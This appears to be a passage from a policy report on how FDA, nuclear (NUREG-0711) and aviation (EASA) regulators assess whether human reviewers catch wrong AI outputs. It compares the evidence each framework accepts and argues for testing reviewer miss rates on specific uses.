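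A change for software that gives a single answer may matter more. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example is software that assigns patients with chronic back pain to a single care pathway, which a professional then reviews. The National Law Review notes that FDA doesn't explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. If the software wrongly treats one option as the only appropriate one, the doctor sees a mistaken recommendation with no alternative beside it.

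### A whole programme for nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews how an applicant deals with human factors from the start of a design until after the plant opens. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711, Revision 3)* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012) sets out the review for applicants who want to build or operate a plant, certify a design or amend a licence. Revision 3 was the newest edition on the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711)* page in April 2025. The document guides NRC staff and has no legal force of its own, but an applicant who departs from it has to satisfy the same staff in another way.

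The review has twelve elements, as it did in the previous edition of NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2004). Applicants study problems at existing plants, decide which functions to give to people and which to machines, analyse the tasks, and work out how many staff they need and with what qualifications. They then design the controls, procedures and training to fit. An AI developer who adds a human reviewer after finding that the model makes mistakes has skipped most of this, including the question of whether checking a long run of mostly correct output is a suitable job for a person.

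The applicant must also test the finished design. Trained crews use a realistic simulator to work through events, including accidents and failures of instruments or displays, and the applicant compares their performance with criteria chosen beforehand. A gauge that gives a plausible but false reading is the nearest equivalent to a wrong AI output. The tests are small, so even if four crews each met such a fault once and all caught it, their true miss rate could still be as high as 53%.

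After the plant opens, the operator monitors whether the crews continue to perform well. AI projects need this last element most, because a test before launch cannot detect complacency that develops later.

### Aviation's rules and their extension to AI

The European certification specification CS 25.1302 requires manufacturers of large aeroplanes to design the flight deck so that crews make fewer errors and can manage those they do make. It assumes that the crew acts in good faith. According to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, no comparable requirement covers the design of air traffic control equipment. Safety assessments in air traffic control must consider people, but not necessarily from a human factors perspective. Rules for AI in a control tower therefore have fewer existing human factors requirements to build on than rules for AI in a cockpit.

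According to the guidance that accompanies CS 25.1302, it is impossible to predict the probability of crew errors. That caution is understandable because the nuclear industry's estimates of human error are rough, but an assessor cannot show how much risk a human reviewer removes without estimating the reviewer's miss rate.

EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, is non-binding and covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. It warns that as AI systems become more reliable, users will depend on them without understanding how they fail. EASA expects commission errors to become more likely as systems take on more authority. The paper says applicants should analyse likely human errors and test the design with as broad a range of users as possible.

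Many of the detailed objectives, however, concern errors in the user's input. The AI should check whether an entry has the right format, warn the pilot if it is wrong and allow a correction. These features are useful, but they may not catch a pilot's acceptance of a wrong recommendation, because the pilot may never enter anything that looks unusual.

Other parts of the paper deal more directly with wrong output. The system should indicate its confidence in each result and monitor whether it is operating in the conditions for which its designers established its performance. If it uses natural speech, it should explain its limits, because a human-like voice can make people expect too much of it. When an AI replaces one of two people who check each other's work, the new procedure should be at least as effective as the old one. For example, if two pilots together miss 10% of a certain kind of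 error (an invented figure), the remaining pilot and the AI should miss no more than 10%. This is the closest EASA comes to setting a pass mark.

EASA also wants operators to keep enough data to reconstruct what the system did and how people responded. Airlines already collect flight data to look for safety problems, so this would extend an existing practice. The records could show that pilots override the AI less often each year, but they could not show whether that is a problem.

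In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers human factors, and EASA planned a second one in 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. In September 2026 *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving toward these domain-specific requirements.

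A proposed third issue of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August 2026, extends its scope to advanced automation, in which the human user may be somewhere else or not present at all (EASA, 2026). An applicant for such a system cannot rely on someone on the spot to catch a wrong output, so most of the evidence of safety has to come from other sources, such as a conventional backup system.

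### The same requirement across the documents

Suppose the maker of the referral software says that nurses will catch its wrong labels. The documents would accept very different things as proof:

| Document | Who follows it | What could count as proof |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI framework | Volunteers | A documented and assessed oversight process |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that want a certificate | Records of the organisation's own checks |
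| FDA's decision support guidance | Makers who want to stay outside the device rules | Information that lets a clinician check the advice, sometimes with a usability test |
| IEC 62366-1 and FDA's human factors guidance | Device makers, in practice | Representative users handling scenarios that could cause harm |
| NUREG-0711 | Applicants to the nuclear regulator, in practice | Simulator tests with trained crews, then monitoring in operation |
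| EASA's 2024 concept paper | Applicants preparing for future rules | Error analysis, user trials and data from operation |

None of them sets a maximum miss rate. The requirements in the upper three rows could be met while the nurse still misses 60% of the wrong labels. The nurse has the letter and could read it, the hospital has a procedure, and the auditor has seen the training records. A device test would probably expose the problem if it included wrong labels. A simulator test like those used in the nuclear industry would also show whether the nurse could keep up with a normal day's letters, and later monitoring would show whether the result lasted.

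Some rules also require less evidence when a human can check the output. The FDA exempts certain software if a clinician can review its advice. EASA (2026) told an Asia-Pacific conference of aviation authorities that AI tools may not need qualification (a formal demonstration that a tool is reliable enough for its job) if someone fully and independently verifies their output. The AI Act has a similar exemption for systems that do not replace proper human review. This is reasonable when the check works. A compiler error is less dangerous if a complete set of tests would catch it. But an engineer who reads an AI's safety analysis and finds it plausible has not independently verified it, and may miss most of its errors.

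The same EASA paper is more careful elsewhere. It states that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Regulators would close much of the gap by asking this before granting any exemption based on human review. A maker could answer with a measured miss rate.

### Whether AI should adopt the sector methods

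The argument for applying these methods to AI is that they deal with human behaviour, which has not changed. A nurse who approves a wrong label and an operator who believes a faulty gauge make much the same mistake. To run a test, an assessor needs a task, some representative users and a few plausible wrong outputs, and a hospital that buys referral software has all of these. Testing the referral letters takes a few hours of staff time, far less than a simulator test for a nuclear plant.

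However, the methods begin with an intended use, and a general-purpose assistant has thousands of uses. A doctor may use the same chatbot to draft a letter, summarise a blood test and look up a drug interaction. If its provider tested 20 tasks, each with three groups of 15 users, it would need 900 participants, or 3,600 a year if it repeated the tests for four new versions. All other tasks would still be untested, including some the provider did not foresee. Microsoft, for example, would have been unlikely to include a police officer researching past football fixtures in any list of tasks to test.

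This objection is strong against making the provider test everything, but much weaker against testing particular uses. A hospital that gives nurses a chatbot to sort referral letters has chosen a task, and the chatbot's other abilities don't affect whether the nurses catch its mistakes. FDA already classifies software by function, so one product can contain some functions that are devices and others that are not. EASA likewise suggests asking applicants for the system's purpose, its limits and what it should not be used for. It also wants the amount of evidence to match the risk and the degree of reliance on the AI, so an organisation would not have to test how well people check the tone of an email.

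The provider of a general-purpose assistant can test features that affect every use. Speeki's article describes a concern that agents that speak in the first person and have a consistent personality encourage people to trust them too much, and EASA has a similar concern about natural speech in the cockpit. Using a few varied tasks, a provider could compare how many planted errors people catch when the assistant sounds confident and when it writes more plainly. The results could improve the product for all its users, including those whose tasks nobody anticipated, though a hospital couldn't use them to determine its own miss rate.

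Updates remain a practical problem for both sides. Nuclear plants and aircraft change slowly, so their operators can plan a new test around each modification. A chatbot's behaviour may change several times a year, sometimes on a date the hospital did not choose. A hospital could keep a fixed set of letters for a quick retest after each update, adding errors that the new version makes. If the provider cannot say when the model will change, the hospital has a good reason not to use it for urgent referrals.
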